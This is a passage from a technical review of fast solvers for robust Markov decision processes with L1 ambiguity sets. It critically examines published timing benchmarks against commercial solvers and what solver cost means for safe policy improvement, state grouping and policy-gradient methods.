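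### Single updates in the 2018 experiments

In 2018, Ho and colleagues reported that their homotopy and bisection methods were over 1,000 times faster on small instances than Gurobi, a commercial optimisation package. They wrote their programs in C++ and ran them on a desktop PC with a 3.4 GHz Intel i7 processor. The test problems were either random, with dense transition probabilities and weights between 0.5 and 2, or from inventory management. Each result is an average over five runs and nine budgets, which range from zero to the largest L1 distance possible with equal weights.

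The timings for separate budgets cover nature's problem for a single state and action, with 50 to 400 next states. The homotopy method was about 1,000 times faster than Gurobi with equal weights but only about 100 times faster with unequal ones. Gurobi took practically the same time in both cases, so the speedup shrank because the homotopy method has to consider more receivers when the weights are unequal. When the method did not discard the next states that can never be receivers, it was only about as fast as a linear programming solver and sometimes slower.

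The shared-budget experiments measured the time to update one state in problems with 25 to 200 states and the same number of actions. Bisection was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than Gurobi in most cases. With 200 states and 200 actions, the speedup reached 1,500 times in the inventory problem and 49,000 times in the random one. The abstract's claim that the gap grows considerably with problem size held only for shared budgets. With separate budgets, the speedup hardly changed.

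The conference slides by Ho and colleagues give absolute times for an inventory problem with 200 states and 200 actions:

| Budget and weights | Gurobi | New method | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, equal weights | 1.1 min | 0.6 s | 110 |
| Separate, unequal weights | 1.2 min | 0.8 s | 90 |
| Shared, equal weights | 16.7 min | 0.7 s | 1,430 |
| Shared, unequal weights | 13.4 min | 1.2 s | 670 |

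An ordinary Bellman update took 0.04 seconds, so the robust updates took 15 to 30 times as long. This is roughly consistent with a logarithmic factor, since the base-2 logarithm of 200 × 200 is about 15. The ratio of 110 in the first row is well below the factor of 1,000 in the paper. A full update also includes work outside nature's problem, which may explain part of the difference.

### 200 updates on two kinds of problem

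The 2021 journal version of the partial policy iteration paper contains larger tests. Ho and colleagues ran them on all threads of a 12-core AMD Ryzen 9 processor with 64 GB of memory, and compared their methods with Gurobi 9.0. The discount factor was 0.995.

In the inventory problem, a retailer whose warehouse holds up to I units can order up to I/2 at a time, and up to I/3 units of unmet demand carry over to later periods. This gives 4I/3 states, so an instance with 1,000 states has 375 actions, although some are unavailable in some states. Demand is random and varies widely, so each action can lead to many next states.

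In the cart-pole problem, a controller balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. Because the positions and speeds are continuous, the experiments used a random sample of points as states, with transition probabilities estimated from simulated moves near those points. The problem has only two actions, and each leads to few next states.

The inventory budgets were 0.2 for each action or 1.0 shared across actions, and the cart-pole budgets were 0.1 in both versions. In the weighted tests, a next state's weight was proportional to the difference between its value and the average value of all states. Nature could not assign probability to transitions with zero nominal probability. This restriction was meant to avoid overly conservative policies, but it also makes nature's problem much smaller when transitions are sparse.

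The table gives the seconds needed for 200 updates of all states:

| Problem | States | Weights | Separate: Gurobi | Separate: homotopy | Shared: Gurobi | Shared: bisection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | 100 | equal | 13.96 | 0.02 | 24.67 | 0.06 |
| Inventory | 500 | equal | 583.20 | 0.36 | 1,715.94 | 19.65 |
| Inventory | 500 | unequal | 440.35 | 20.69 | 655.00 | 36.24 |
| Inventory | 1,000 | equal | over 10,000 | 20.00 | over 10,000 | 51.97 |
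| Inventory | 1,000 | unequal | 4,071.47 | 109.27 | 3,752.21 | 163.32 |
| Cart-pole | 1,000 | equal | 9.50 | 0.18 | 19.85 | 1.94 |
| Cart-pole | 4,000 | equal | 23.39 | 1.91 | 23.29 | 1.76 |
| Cart-pole | 4,000 | unequal | 19.96 | 2.05 | 21.16 | 2.14 |

With 500 inventory states and equal weights, the new methods were 1,600 times faster than Gurobi for separate budgets and 87 times faster for a shared budget. With unequal weights, they were 21 and 18 times faster, respectively. This drop in speedup is a serious limitation because unequal weights are the main reason to use the more general algorithm.

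The speedups were also small on the cart-pole problem. Ho and colleagues describe them as about 10- to 20-fold, but the ratio was below 10 in seven of their twelve comparisons. The homotopy method took 1.90 seconds with 2,000 states and 1.91 seconds with 4,000, although the number of state-action pairs doubled. Most of that time was therefore probably a fixed cost, such as managing parallel threads, and the algorithm itself may be faster than these times suggest.

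### Full solves

The same paper compares full solves by value iteration, robust modified policy iteration (RMPI) and partial policy iteration (PPI). All three use the fast updates, so the comparison isolates the effect of needing fewer updates. Each run stopped when the largest change in an update was at most 0.1 for inventory or 0.01 for cart-pole. RMPI works only with separate budgets. Times are in seconds.

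| Problem | States | Weights | Separate: value iteration | Separate: RMPI | Separate: PPI | Shared: value iteration | Shared: PPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | 100 | equal | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 3.52 | 0.15 |
| Inventory | 500 | equal | 1.39 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 24.69 | 2.71 |
| Inventory | 500 | unequal | 140.53 | 5.69 | 2.11 | 276.63 | 16.76 |
| Inventory | 1,000 | equal | 8.65 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 217.90 | 13.98 |
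| Inventory | 1,000 | unequal | 393.90 | 14.36 | 6.90 | 519.21 | 163.18 |
| Cart-pole | 1,000 | equal | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Cart-pole | 20,000 | equal | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 16.24 | 2.40 |
| Cart-pole | 20,000 | unequal | 6.37 | 3.22 | 0.62 | 28.50 | 9.30 |

PPI was never slower than value iteration. Its largest speedup was 73-fold, on an inventory problem with 100 states, separate budgets and unequal weights. With separate budgets, the speedups were generally larger for inventory, which has many actions to compare, than for cart-pole. PPI and value iteration tied on the smallest of these cart-pole problems with equal weights. With shared budgets, the speedups ranged from 3-fold to 23-fold.

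RMPI was more than twice as fast as PPI on the two larger inventory problems with equal weights. On those problems, PPI solved a system of linear equations in each evaluation step, which may have taken longer than RMPI's many quick updates. On the cart-pole problems, PPI used plain sweeps instead, because the matrices would have been too large. Ho and colleagues fixed the number of updates in each RMPI evaluation at 1,000 without tuning it. Tuning might make RMPI faster, so the results where it was slower are weak evidence against it.

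### Testing the claim of four orders of magnitude

Ho and colleagues conclude that PPI with fast updates is up to four orders of magnitude faster than value iteration with Gurobi, a commercial solver, for both separate and shared budgets. Neither table gives a completed running time for value iteration with Gurobi. Multiplying the speedup of a single update by the speedup of PPI over value iteration gives an estimate of the combined speedup, assuming Gurobi and the fast methods need the same number of updates.

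For 500 inventory states with equal weights and separate budgets, the estimate is 1,620 × 9.9, or about 16,000, which supports the claim. With unequal weights, it falls to about 1,400. On the cart-pole problem with 1,000 states, the estimates are between 40 and 60 for every combination of weights and budgets.

The evidence is weaker for shared budgets. The estimated ratio is about 800 for 500 inventory states with equal weights and 73 for 1,000 states with unequal weights. The highest estimate, about 9,600, is for 100 states with equal weights, but the two tables are inconsistent for this problem. At 0.06 seconds for 200 updates, the 3.52 seconds of value iteration would correspond to about 11,700 updates. However, rewards in this problem are at most about 150 per period, so the contraction bound guarantees the required accuracy within roughly 1,500 updates when starting from zero. With Gurobi,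 1,500 updates would take about 185 seconds, or 1,200 times as long as PPI.

The opposite inconsistency appears for 1,000 states with equal weights and separate budgets, where the same division gives only 87 updates, while most other inventory rows give several hundred or more. Single entries may therefore be off by a factor of about ten, so small differences between rows mean little.

The tables support a speedup over Gurobi of four orders of magnitude for separate budgets with equal weights on the inventory problem, and of at least three orders for shared budgets. For the problem with 1,000 states and equal weights, the estimated speedup of 3,000 is a lower bound because Gurobi reached the time limit of 10,000 seconds.

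### The 2026 experiments

In February 2026, Ho and colleagues tested their projection method for shared budgets against newer versions of three commercial solvers: CPLEX 22.1.1, Gurobi 13.0 and MOSEK 11.1. Every program ran on a single thread of an AMD EPYC server processor with 32 GB of memory, so the times are not directly comparable with the 2021 times.

The random problems had 10 to 100 states and either 10 actions or as many actions as states. Each action could lead to about 30 percent of the states. The discount factor was 0.99, the L1 budget was 0.1 and all the weights were equal. The tests included ten random problems of each size and 15 standard benchmarks, among them small grid worlds, blackjack, and a taxi that picks up and delivers passengers.

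With 100 next states, the projection alone took 3.4 microseconds, compared with 912 for Gurobi. Across all sizes of random problem, the projection was 240 to 1,500 times faster than the three solvers.

General-purpose solvers have to set up each small problem before solving it, and this overhead could explain much of the gap. Gurobi's time rose from 193 microseconds at 10 states to 912 at 100, or about 8 microseconds per additional state. A straight line through these two points gives a rough estimate of the fixed overhead, about 113 microseconds, which is more than half the total at 10 states but only an eighth at 100. The projection's time rose by 0.033 microseconds per additional state, so even excluding fixed overhead, it would be about 240 times faster than Gurobi.

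For a complete update of one state with L1 balls, the gap was smaller, at 10 to 430 times. One reason is that Ho and colleagues gave the commercial solvers a simplified version of the problem, with the maximum and minimum already exchanged. This makes the comparison fairer than one with the original linear program.

The next table gives the seconds for value iteration with L1 balls, run until the largest change was below 10⁻⁵:

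| Problem | Projection | Homotopy | CPLEX | Gurobi | MOSEK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, S = 10, A = 10 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 8.76 | 9.35 | 35.60 |
| Random, S = 50, A = 10 | 4.79 | 25.78 | 247.83 | 230.86 | 747.41 |
| Random, S = 100, A = 10 | 23.19 | 379.10 | 1,272.28 | 1,081.04 | 2,934.97 |
| Random, S = 100, A = 100 | 103.71 | 4,240.86 | 16,941.10 | 32,160.25 | 33,363.20 |
| Inventory benchmark | 5.10 | 2.56 | 107.97 | 108.56 | 320.69 |
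| Blackjack | 77.78 | 30.41 | 1,653.75 | 1,061.72 | 3,014.06 |
| Taxi | 560.31 | 31.23 | 7,869.75 | 10,059.20 | 33,971.10 |

On the largest random problem, the projection method took less than two minutes, while the fastest commercial solver took almost five hours. The projection method was also 41 times faster than the homotopy method with bisection. But the homotopy method was faster on all 15 benchmarks, including by a factor of 18 on the taxi problem. Ho and colleagues describe the homotopy method as competitive on smaller instances, which understates this result, since the standard taxi problem has 500 states.

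Sparsity is a more likely explanation than size. In the standard taxi problem, each action has one certain outcome, so nature can take probability from only one state. The homotopy method therefore needs very little computation, while the projection method still sorts all the states.

The advantage on the random problems also needs a different explanation. Ho and colleagues call it consistent with the complexity bounds, but with equal weights the two methods have nearly the same bounds. When the number of states doubled from 50 to 100, with 10 actions, the homotopy update took 7.4 times as long and the projection update 2.4 times as long. Equal weights leave only one useful receiver, so the homotopy time should have little more than doubled. The code in this comparison probably did not exploit that fact. The random tests also did not include unequal weights, the case where the 2021 timings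 showed the greatest need for a faster method.

The new methods' gains over MOSEK ranged from modest to large for the other ambiguity sets. With 100 states and 10 actions, value iteration with a 2-norm ball took 161 seconds with the new methods and 834 with MOSEK. With the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the times were 160 and 11,914 seconds. On all random problems with 30 or more states and equally many actions, MOSEK had numerical problems with both the Kullback-Leibler divergence and the Burg entropy, while the new methods solved every one. The largest took them 547 seconds with the Kullback-Leibler divergence and 370 with the Burg entropy.

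All the full solves in this study use value iteration, so they do not show how much time PPI would save with the projection method. The tables also lack times for ordinary MDPs, so the claim that robust problems often take only a logarithmic factor longer rests on the complexity bounds and the older measurements.

### Independent work and available software

All the timings above come from the developers of the new methods, who also implemented or configured the competing methods. The largest problems have 1,000 states with dense transitions or 20,000 with sparse ones. None of the three papers reports measured memory use, although the nominal probabilities alone could take 3 GB to store for the largest inventory problem.

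*Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) is the closest independent work, but it has a different aim. It presents a general solver for sa-rectangular problems, focuses on undiscounted objectives such as total reward or long-run average reward per period, and reports solving instances with a million states in under a minute. The solver accepts any ambiguity set with finitely many corners, including L1 balls, as well as sets with curved boundaries, such as 2-norm balls, provided that every distribution in the set allows the same next states.

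Earlier solvers that treated a robust MDP as a game listed every corner of the ambiguity set as a separate move for nature, which can take exponential space. Meggendorfer and colleagues instead compute nature's best move on demand, as the methods for L1 balls do. They added ambiguity sets to established benchmark models and found their approach several orders of magnitude faster on them than existing tools.

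The million-state result is little evidence of speed on dense problems. A dense model with a million states would contain 10¹² probabilities for each action, too many for an ordinary computer to process in a minute. The comparison also used different competitors, namely earlier algorithms for long-run average rewards and two tools for ambiguity sets that give an interval for each probability. The result therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the speedups of the homotopy, bisection and projection methods.

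Meggendorfer and colleagues also criticise both interval tools for stopping without a guarantee on the error. Such a guarantee is difficult to obtain for undiscounted rewards, but when the discount factor is below 1, the contraction bound from the first section provides a reliable stopping rule.

Code is publicly available for all the main approaches:

| Software | Ambiguity sets | Type of problem |
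|---|---|---|
| craam2 | Weighted L1 balls | Discounted, separate or shared budgets |
| fast-robust-mdps | L1 and 2-norm balls, Kullback-Leibler, Burg | Discounted, shared budgets |
| Prototype by Meggendorfer and colleagues | Sets with finitely many corners, and sets with fixed next states | Mainly undiscounted, sa-rectangular |
| PRISM | Intervals | Total reward |
| IntervalMDP.jl | Intervals | Discounted reward, or the probability of reaching a target |

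Ho and colleagues ran the 2021 experiments with craam2, a C++ library, and published the exact test problems as data files. The repository for the 2026 study, fast-robust-mdps, contains the code, instances and results. Other researchers could therefore rerun both studies, add unequal weights to the random problems and measure memory use. They could also use IntervalMDP.jl, a package designed for parallel computation, as an outside comparison for L∞ balls with separate budgets.

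## What solver cost means for safe policy improvement on large state spaces

A hospital or retailer considering a new policy usually has an old one in use, the baseline policy, and a log of past decisions and their outcomes. If trying new actions on patients or customers is too risky, the new policy has to come from the log alone. Safe policy improvement means computing a policy that, with high probability, does at least as well as the baseline. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, judged existing methods for learning from a fixed log to be either unsafe or too computationally demanding. Fast solvers for robust MDPs with L1 balls have removed much of the computational burden, so we can check whether it was the real obstacle.

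### The robust recipe

Let ρ(π, p) be the return of policy π, meaning its expected total discounted reward from the start of the process if the transition probabilities are p. The true probabilities p* are unknown. Given the log and the baseline π_B, an algorithm has to find a policy π such that

$$\Pr\big[\rho(\pi,p^{\star})\ge\rho(\pi_B,p^{\star})-\zeta\big]\ge 1-\delta$$

Here ζ is the loss the user tolerates and δ is the allowed probability of failure. An algorithm that always returned the baseline would satisfy this condition, so a useful one must also find improvements reasonably often.

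Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, describe the standard robust method:

1. *Estimate.* For each state-action pair, count the records N in the log and use the observed frequencies as the nominal distribution.
2. *Set the budgets.* Give each pair an L1 budget of √((2/N) ln(SA·2^S/δ)). All the balls together then contain the true probabilities with probability at least 1 − δ.
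3. *Solve.* Compute the optimal robust policy and its worst-case return.
4. *Test.* Compute the highest return that the baseline could have under any model in the ambiguity set. Deploy the new policy if its worst case is better than that, and otherwise keep the baseline.

If the ambiguity set contains p*, the new policy's return is at least its worst case and the baseline's return is at most its best case, so a policy that passes the test is an improvement. The fourth step needs no new software, because reversing the sign of every reward turns computing the baseline's best case into an ordinary robust policy evaluation.

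The test is stricter than necessary because it can evaluate the new policy under one model and the baseline under a different one. In an example by Petrik and colleagues, both policies pass through a state with an uncertain outcome, worth either 10 or −10, and the new policy earns 1 more elsewhere, so it is better in either case. But the test compares the new policy's worst return, −9, with the baseline's best, 10, and keeps the baseline.

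Maximising the smallest improvement over the baseline, with both policies evaluated on the same model, would avoid this mistake. Petrik and colleagues show that this problem is NP-hard. Their approximation sets the budgets of the baseline's actions to zero, which leaves a robust MDP that the fast solvers can handle. In *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026) prove that even comparing two policies is coNP-hard for sa-rectangular sets, which rules out a fast general method under standard assumptions. The comparison is easy if the policies have no uncertain state-action pair in common. Nature's choices for the two policies then never conflict, so the acceptance test is exact.

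### How many solves a user needs

One pass through the recipe takes one robust solve and one robust evaluation, but users may want to repeat it with smaller budgets because the budget formula is conservative. Balls with the same centre are nested, so a user who picks among several budgets after seeing the results keeps only the confidence level of the smallest budget tried.

Changing the weights requires extra solves. Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, first solve the estimated MDP without robustness and use its values to choose weights that narrow the ambiguity set in the direction that matters. They then recalculate the budgets and solve the robust MDP. Each round takes one ordinary solve and one robust solve, and the robust solve uses unequal weights, which are the slowest case for the L1 solvers.

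A retailer who updates the data weekly and tries ten budgets each time solves 520 robust MDPs a year. Based on the 2021 timings by Ho and colleagues for the inventory problem with 1,000 states and unequal weights, solving all 520 would take about an hour with partial policy iteration and roughly three months with value iteration using Gurobi.

Researchers need far more solves than users do, because checking that a method rarely fails takes many simulated logs. Laroche and colleagues repeated their experiments 100,000 times. With ten log sizes and ten confidence levels, their design called for up to ten million robust solves on a grid with only 25 states. At the single-thread speeds Ho and colleagues measured in 2026, value iteration would take about 16 months to do these solves with Gurobi and a day and a half with the projection method. Slow solvers have therefore limited the evidence about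 robust methods, and the comparison omits the approximate regret method partly because it needed too much computation for such tests to be practical.

### Memory and time with 100,000 states

With 100,000 states and 10 actions, there are a million state-action pairs. If each pair can lead to every state, the nominal model has 10¹¹ probabilities, which take 800 GB at 8 bytes each. An ordinary MDP would need the same storage. If each pair leads to only 20 next states, the model has 2 × 10⁷ probabilities and takes 160 MB, plus some space to record which next states they refer to.

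Models estimated from logs are sparse. A log of 20 million transitions gives at most 20 million nonzero frequencies, however many states there are. The model becomes dense only if the user adds a prior or a smoothing rule that gives every next state a nonzero probability.

This sparsity is lost if nature moves probability to states outside the 20 observed ones. The norm and the weights determine whether this slows the solver. The operation counts in the table are for separate budgets, omit constant factors, and assume that rewards do not depend on the next state.

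| Model | Numbers stored | Operations per update |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MDP, dense | 10¹¹ | 10¹¹ |
| Ordinary MDP, 20 successors | 2 × 10⁷ | 2 × 10⁷ |
| L1, equal weights, nature may use any state | 2 × 10⁷ | 9 × 10⁷ |
| L1, different weights for every pair, nature may use any state | 10¹¹ | 1.7 × 10¹² |
| L1, different weights for every pair, observed successors only | 4 × 10⁷ | 9 × 10⁷ |

With equal weights, the state with the lowest value is the best receiver for every pair, so the solver can find it once per update and then sort only the 20 possible donors of each pair. If the weights differ for every pair, any of the 100,000 states might be the best receiver, and storing the weights alone takes as much memory as a dense model. A compromise is to give each next state one weight that applies to all pairs. The projection method can then build its lower envelope once per update and reuse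 it for every pair.

An unweighted L∞ ball also preserves sparsity. Nature can take at most ξ from each of the 20 successors and give up to ξ to each receiver, so it needs only about 20 receivers, which the solver can read from one sorted list of all states. With a 2-norm ball, small changes add little to the norm, so nature may spread probability over thousands of states.

Restricting nature to observed successors, as Ho and colleagues did in their 2021 experiments, makes all these problems small. If the running time of partial policy iteration grows in proportion to the number of state-action pairs, a million pairs would take about 15 seconds, based on their largest cart-pole result with separate budgets and unequal weights. The evaluation step should use plain sweeps, since a full matrix for 100,000 states would need 80 GB.

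Restricting the ambiguity set to next states seen in the data can invalidate the guarantee. A next state with a true probability of 5 percent is absent from 20 records 36 percent of the time. If that state is a breakdown or a death, the robust policy offers no protection against it. The restriction is safe only when the user knows from physics or accounting which transitions are impossible, as with a battery that cannot charge fully in one minute.

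### How much data a useful guarantee needs

The factor 2^S appears in the budget formula because the bound has to hold for every set of next states at once. If the user knows that each state-action pair has only k possible next states, the factor becomes 2^k. The table gives the number of records needed for a budget of 0.2 with δ = 0.05, assuming the log covers all pairs equally.

| Problem | Records per pair, any next state | Total | Records per pair, known successors | Total |
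|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 states, 4 actions, 4 successors | 1,250 | 1.2 × 10⁵ | 520 | 5 × 10⁴ |
| 1,000 states, 10 actions, 20 successors | 35,000 | 3.5 × 10⁸ | 1,300 | 1.3 × 10⁷ |
| 100,000 states, 10 actions, 20 successors | 3.5 million | 3.5 × 10¹² | 1,530 | 1.5 × 10⁹ |

For the largest problem without known successors, the log would contain 35 times as many records as the dense model has probabilities. Even with known successors, a website that logs a million decisions a day would need about four years to collect the data for a solve that takes seconds. It would need longer in practice because a baseline rarely takes all ten actions equally often. If the baseline never takes an action in some state, the log contains no evidence about that action's effects there, and nature may choose any distribution for that state and action.

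A budget of 0.2 is still large, because it lets nature move a tenth of the probability to the worst state at every step. At this scale, the shortage of data is a much more serious problem than the computation needed to solve the robust MDP.

### The comparison with baseline bootstrapping

Laroche and colleagues compared robust MDPs with a much simpler alternative, safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB). SPIBB treats a state-action pair as uncertain if the log contains fewer records of it than a threshold the user sets. The new policy copies the baseline's probability for every uncertain action and gives the remaining probability to the well-observed action with the highest estimated value.

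Suppose four actions have estimated values of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the baseline takes them with probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. If the first and last actions are uncertain, SPIBB chooses the probabilities 0.1, 0, 0.7 and 0.2. A variant may reduce the probability of an uncertain action but not increase it, which gives 0, 0, 0.8 and 0.2. Each version solves a single estimated MDP by policy iteration under its own constraint. Laroche and colleagues describe the extra computation over ordinary policy iteration as insignificant, but do not report running times for the robust solver.

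Their main test was a 5 × 5 grid with a reward of 1 for reaching the far corner and γ = 0.95. Moves went in the intended direction 75 percent of the time. The baseline had a return of 0.4 and the optimal policy 0.6. The logs contained between 10 and 10,000 trajectories, and the results included the average over all runs and over the worst 1 percent.

The robust acceptance test failed on every log with fewer than 50,000 trajectories, so the complete robust method returned the baseline each time. Without the test, the robust policy was worse on average than the policy computed by treating the estimated model as correct. It tended to stay in the middle of the grid, where the log had the most records, and never headed for the goal. The SPIBB variant outperformed the baseline even in the worst 1 percent of runs.

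A faster solver would not have changed these results. A return of 0.4 corresponds to trajectories of roughly 20 steps, so the largest logs had about 2,000 records per pair on average. If the records were spread evenly, the budget for δ = 0.1 would be about 0.16. In the baseline's best case, nature could then move a probability of 0.08 straight to the goal at every step. That alone would give the baseline a return of

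$$\frac{0.08}{1-0.95\times 0.92}\approx 0.63$$

The optimal policy's true return is only 0.6, so no policy could pass the test as long as the set contained the true model.

Lowering the confidence level did not help either. Laroche and colleagues varied δ from 0.05 to 1 and saw little difference, because with 25 states the term 2^S dominates the logarithm in the budget formula. Even δ = 1, which gives no confidence at all, makes the budgets only about 6 percent smaller.

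In the same experiment, the reward-adjusted MDP shows how far the theoretical bounds are from useful values. This method subtracts a penalty of c/√N from the reward of each pair. The theoretical value of c was about 100, but the method worked well only near c = 0.003. At 0.004 its policy avoided the goal, and at 0.002 the penalty had almost no effect. With the tuned value, its average return was among the best, but it sometimes did much worse than the baseline on small logs.

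However, the experiment was a hard test for robust MDPs. Nature could move probability to any cell, including the goal, although an agent on the grid can only reach neighbouring cells. Ambiguity sets restricted to neighbouring cells would have ruled out the jump to the goal in the calculation above. The rewards were also uncertain, and the L1 balls used equal weights. The results are strong evidence against generic L1 balls, but they don't show how well a carefully designed ambiguity set would do.

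SPIBB's success does not come from a better certificate either. Its safety theorem bounds the loss relative to the baseline by

$$\zeta=\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_{\wedge}}\ln\frac{2SA\,2^{S}}{\delta}}-g$$

where V_max is the largest possible return, N∧ the threshold and g the improvement over the baseline in the estimated MDP. With a threshold of 10 and δ = 0.1, the first term is about 180 on a grid where no return exceeds 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take a threshold of 32 million records. SPIBB was safe in the experiments because it changed the baseline only where data were plentiful, and the theorem says almost nothing about thresholds that small. The better-performing variant has no safety theorem at all.

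Results were more mixed on random MDPs with 4 actions and 4 successors per state-action pair. With a poor baseline, trusting the estimated model was safe and best on average for small logs, while SPIBB was too conservative. Only the SPIBB algorithms remained safe in the worst runs when the baseline was close to optimal.

### Later studies of bootstrapping

*Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) compared many of these algorithms but left out robust MDPs, citing the earlier results, so it does not independently replicate the robust method's failure. It does confirm the data problem for the provably safe algorithms, whose bounds became useful only with huge amounts of data.

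Scholl and colleagues also found an error in the safety proof of Soft-SPIBB, a version that allows small changes to uncertain actions. The proof assumes that uncertainty does not grow too quickly from one step to the next. But if a state leads to n others with equal probability, each has about 1/n as many records, so its error bound is about √n times as large. For γ = 0.95, two successors are enough to violate the assumption. They repaired the algorithm and proved the new version safe, but a heuristic version without a proof performed best in their benchmarks.

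Soft-SPIBB limits the sum over actions of an error bound times the change in the action's probability, which keeps the policy within a weighted L1 ball around the baseline. The exact version solves a linear program in each state and takes considerably longer than an approximation with similar results. This program has the same form as nature's problem, with actions in place of next states and maximisation in place of minimisation, so the fast L1 methods could solve it exactly.

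Newer work still treats data as the main obstacle. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the model-based guarantee requires substantial data and presents SPIBB as the practical alternative. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) finds the SPIBB threshold by binary search, using a bound that divides δ by 2S²A². With 100,000 states and 10 actions, the natural logarithm of this factor is about 28, compared with about 69,000 for 2^S.

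Robust sets can also be made narrower. Behzadian and colleagues show that the robust guarantee falls short of the best one attainable at the same confidence level by at most the set's largest span divided by 1 − γ. The span is the difference between the highest and lowest expected values the set allows for one state-action pair. In their example, an action has outcomes worth 0.25, 0.25 and −1, with estimated probabilities of 0.48, 0.48 and 0.04, so its expected value is about 0.2. At 80 percent confidence, a ball with equal weights guarantees −0.06. Optimised weights raise the guarantee to 0.16 with a set of about the same volume.

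Knowing part of the dynamics helps even more. Petrik and colleagues studied a battery that buys and sells energy. The physics of charging is well understood, so only the transitions between 10 price levels were uncertain, not those of all 1,000 state-action pairs. Each record therefore provides information about many pairs. Their approximate regret method improved on the baseline and did best in most cases, although the results are averages over only five runs.

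Solver speed affects safe policy improvement indirectly. Optimised weights require the unequal-weight solvers, and users have to try several ambiguity sets before they find a useful one. Slow solvers would discourage this search. Even with fast solvers, the data determine how narrow a valid set can be.

### Grouping states and sharing factors

Some problems have too many states even for a sparse table. Grouping similar states is the simplest remedy. If 1,000 groups replace 100,000 states, a dense model with 10 actions has 10⁷ probabilities and takes 80 MB. The exact L1 solvers apply to the groups without change.

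The statistical guarantee does not carry over to grouped states, because a group's transition probabilities depend on which of its states the policy visits. Suppose a group contains two states, and an action succeeds with probability 0.9 in one and 0.1 in the other. If the baseline policy visits both equally often, the estimated probability is 0.5, and more data only make this estimate look more certain. If the new policy visits only the second state, the true distribution is at an L1 distance of 0.8 from the estimate. A budget that shrinks as the number of records grows would eventually exclude the true distribution.

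Petrik and Subramanian addressed this problem in 2014 by letting nature choose the mixture of states within each group. The computed worst case then covers the error from grouping, but the ambiguity set has to be wide if the states in a group differ much.

Shared factors are a more flexible form of compression. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, discuss sets in which every transition distribution is a mixture of r common distributions:

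$$p_{sa}(s')=\sum_{i=1}^{r}\phi_i(s,a)\,w_i(s')$$

The mixing weights φ are known, and nature chooses each factor wᵢ from its own set. If these sets are L1 balls, a robust Bellman update solves only r L1 problems, each exactly, and combines the results for all state-action pairs. With r = 50 factors, the example with 100,000 states stores 55 million numbers (440 MB) and solves 50 inner problems per update instead of a million. The guarantee now depends on the assumption that the true probabilities have this form with the given φ, because the ambiguity set does not cover errors in φ.

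A neural network or linear function can also replace the table of values. The exact L1 solver still works for any state-action pair with a stored nominal distribution, because it needs values only at the possible next states. But the program must refit the function after every update, and refitting may enlarge differences between value functions, so the updates are no longer guaranteed to converge. The fitted values may also be too high, so the computed worst case may not be a lower bound on the return. If the fitting error is at most ε in every state, subtracting ε/(1 − γ) restores the bound, but checking a finite sample of states cannot establish such an ε for the rest.

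### Policy gradient methods and the 2026 counterexamples

Policy gradient methods adjust a policy's parameters in small steps and avoid a separate optimisation in every state. *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* (Wang, Ho and Petrik, 2023) uses an inner loop to find nearly worst-case transition probabilities for the current policy, and an outer loop to move the policy along its gradient under those probabilities. The inner loop's tolerance shrinks over time, an idea borrowed from partial policy iteration.

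In the tabular case with L1 balls, the inner loop is a robust policy evaluation, so the exact L1 solvers apply. For large problems, Wang and colleagues describe nature's probabilities with a few parameters, based on Kullback-Leibler sets. The inner loop then searches over these parameters by gradient steps and doesn't use the exact solvers.

Wang and colleagues claimed that the method reaches a globally optimal policy for any compact ambiguity set, rectangular or not, if the inner loop is accurate enough. The claim relies on subgradient dominance, a property that rules out policies that are far from optimal but that no small change can improve. Kitamura and colleagues disproved the claim with an example that has three states, two actions and two possible models, and that uses costs instead of rewards. For γ = 0.9, the worst-case cost is 0.1 for always taking the first action and 0.505 for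 always taking the second. But every small change to the second policy raises its worst-case cost, so gradient steps that start there stay nearby.

Such traps can arise when several models are equally bad for the current policy but require different changes to it. Better gradients do not remove the difficulty, because with a finite list of possible models, the worst-case cost and its gradient are easy to compute, but finding a nearly optimal policy is NP-hard. For γ = 0.9 and total costs of at most 10, it is NP-hard even to find a policy whose worst-case cost is within about 3.6 of the optimum.

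Subgradient dominance and convergence to the optimum both hold for L1 balls with separate budgets. Subgradient dominance also holds for the sets with shared factors. Whether it holds for s-rectangular sets, including L1 balls with a shared budget, is an open question, though Kitamura and colleagues conjecture that it does. Users who can store the table can already solve the shared-budget problem by dynamic programming with the bisection methods.

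Even the positive result offers little assurance on large state spaces. The bound on the number of steps grows with 1/ε⁴, 1/(1 − γ)¹⁸, and the fourth power of the inverse of the smallest starting probability. Every state needs a positive starting probability, so with 100,000 states the last factor alone is at least 10²⁰. Actual runs may converge much sooner, but users can't determine from the theorem when to stop.

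The policy gradient method by Kumar and colleagues avoids the inner loop by using a formula for the worst-case model. In the relaxed norm balls described earlier, which allow negative probabilities, this model is the nominal one plus a rank-one matrix, which is a product of two vectors. A program can store the sparse nominal model and the two vectors, and computing the gradient takes about as much work as in an ordinary MDP. Kumar and colleagues report updates about 100 times faster than those of earlier robust gradient methods. The method does not use the exact L1 solver, and the relaxation can make the guarantee far too pessimistic. For shared budgets, the method also relied on the convergence proof by Wang and colleagues, so whether it converges to the optimum is now an open question.

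### Learning without a stored model

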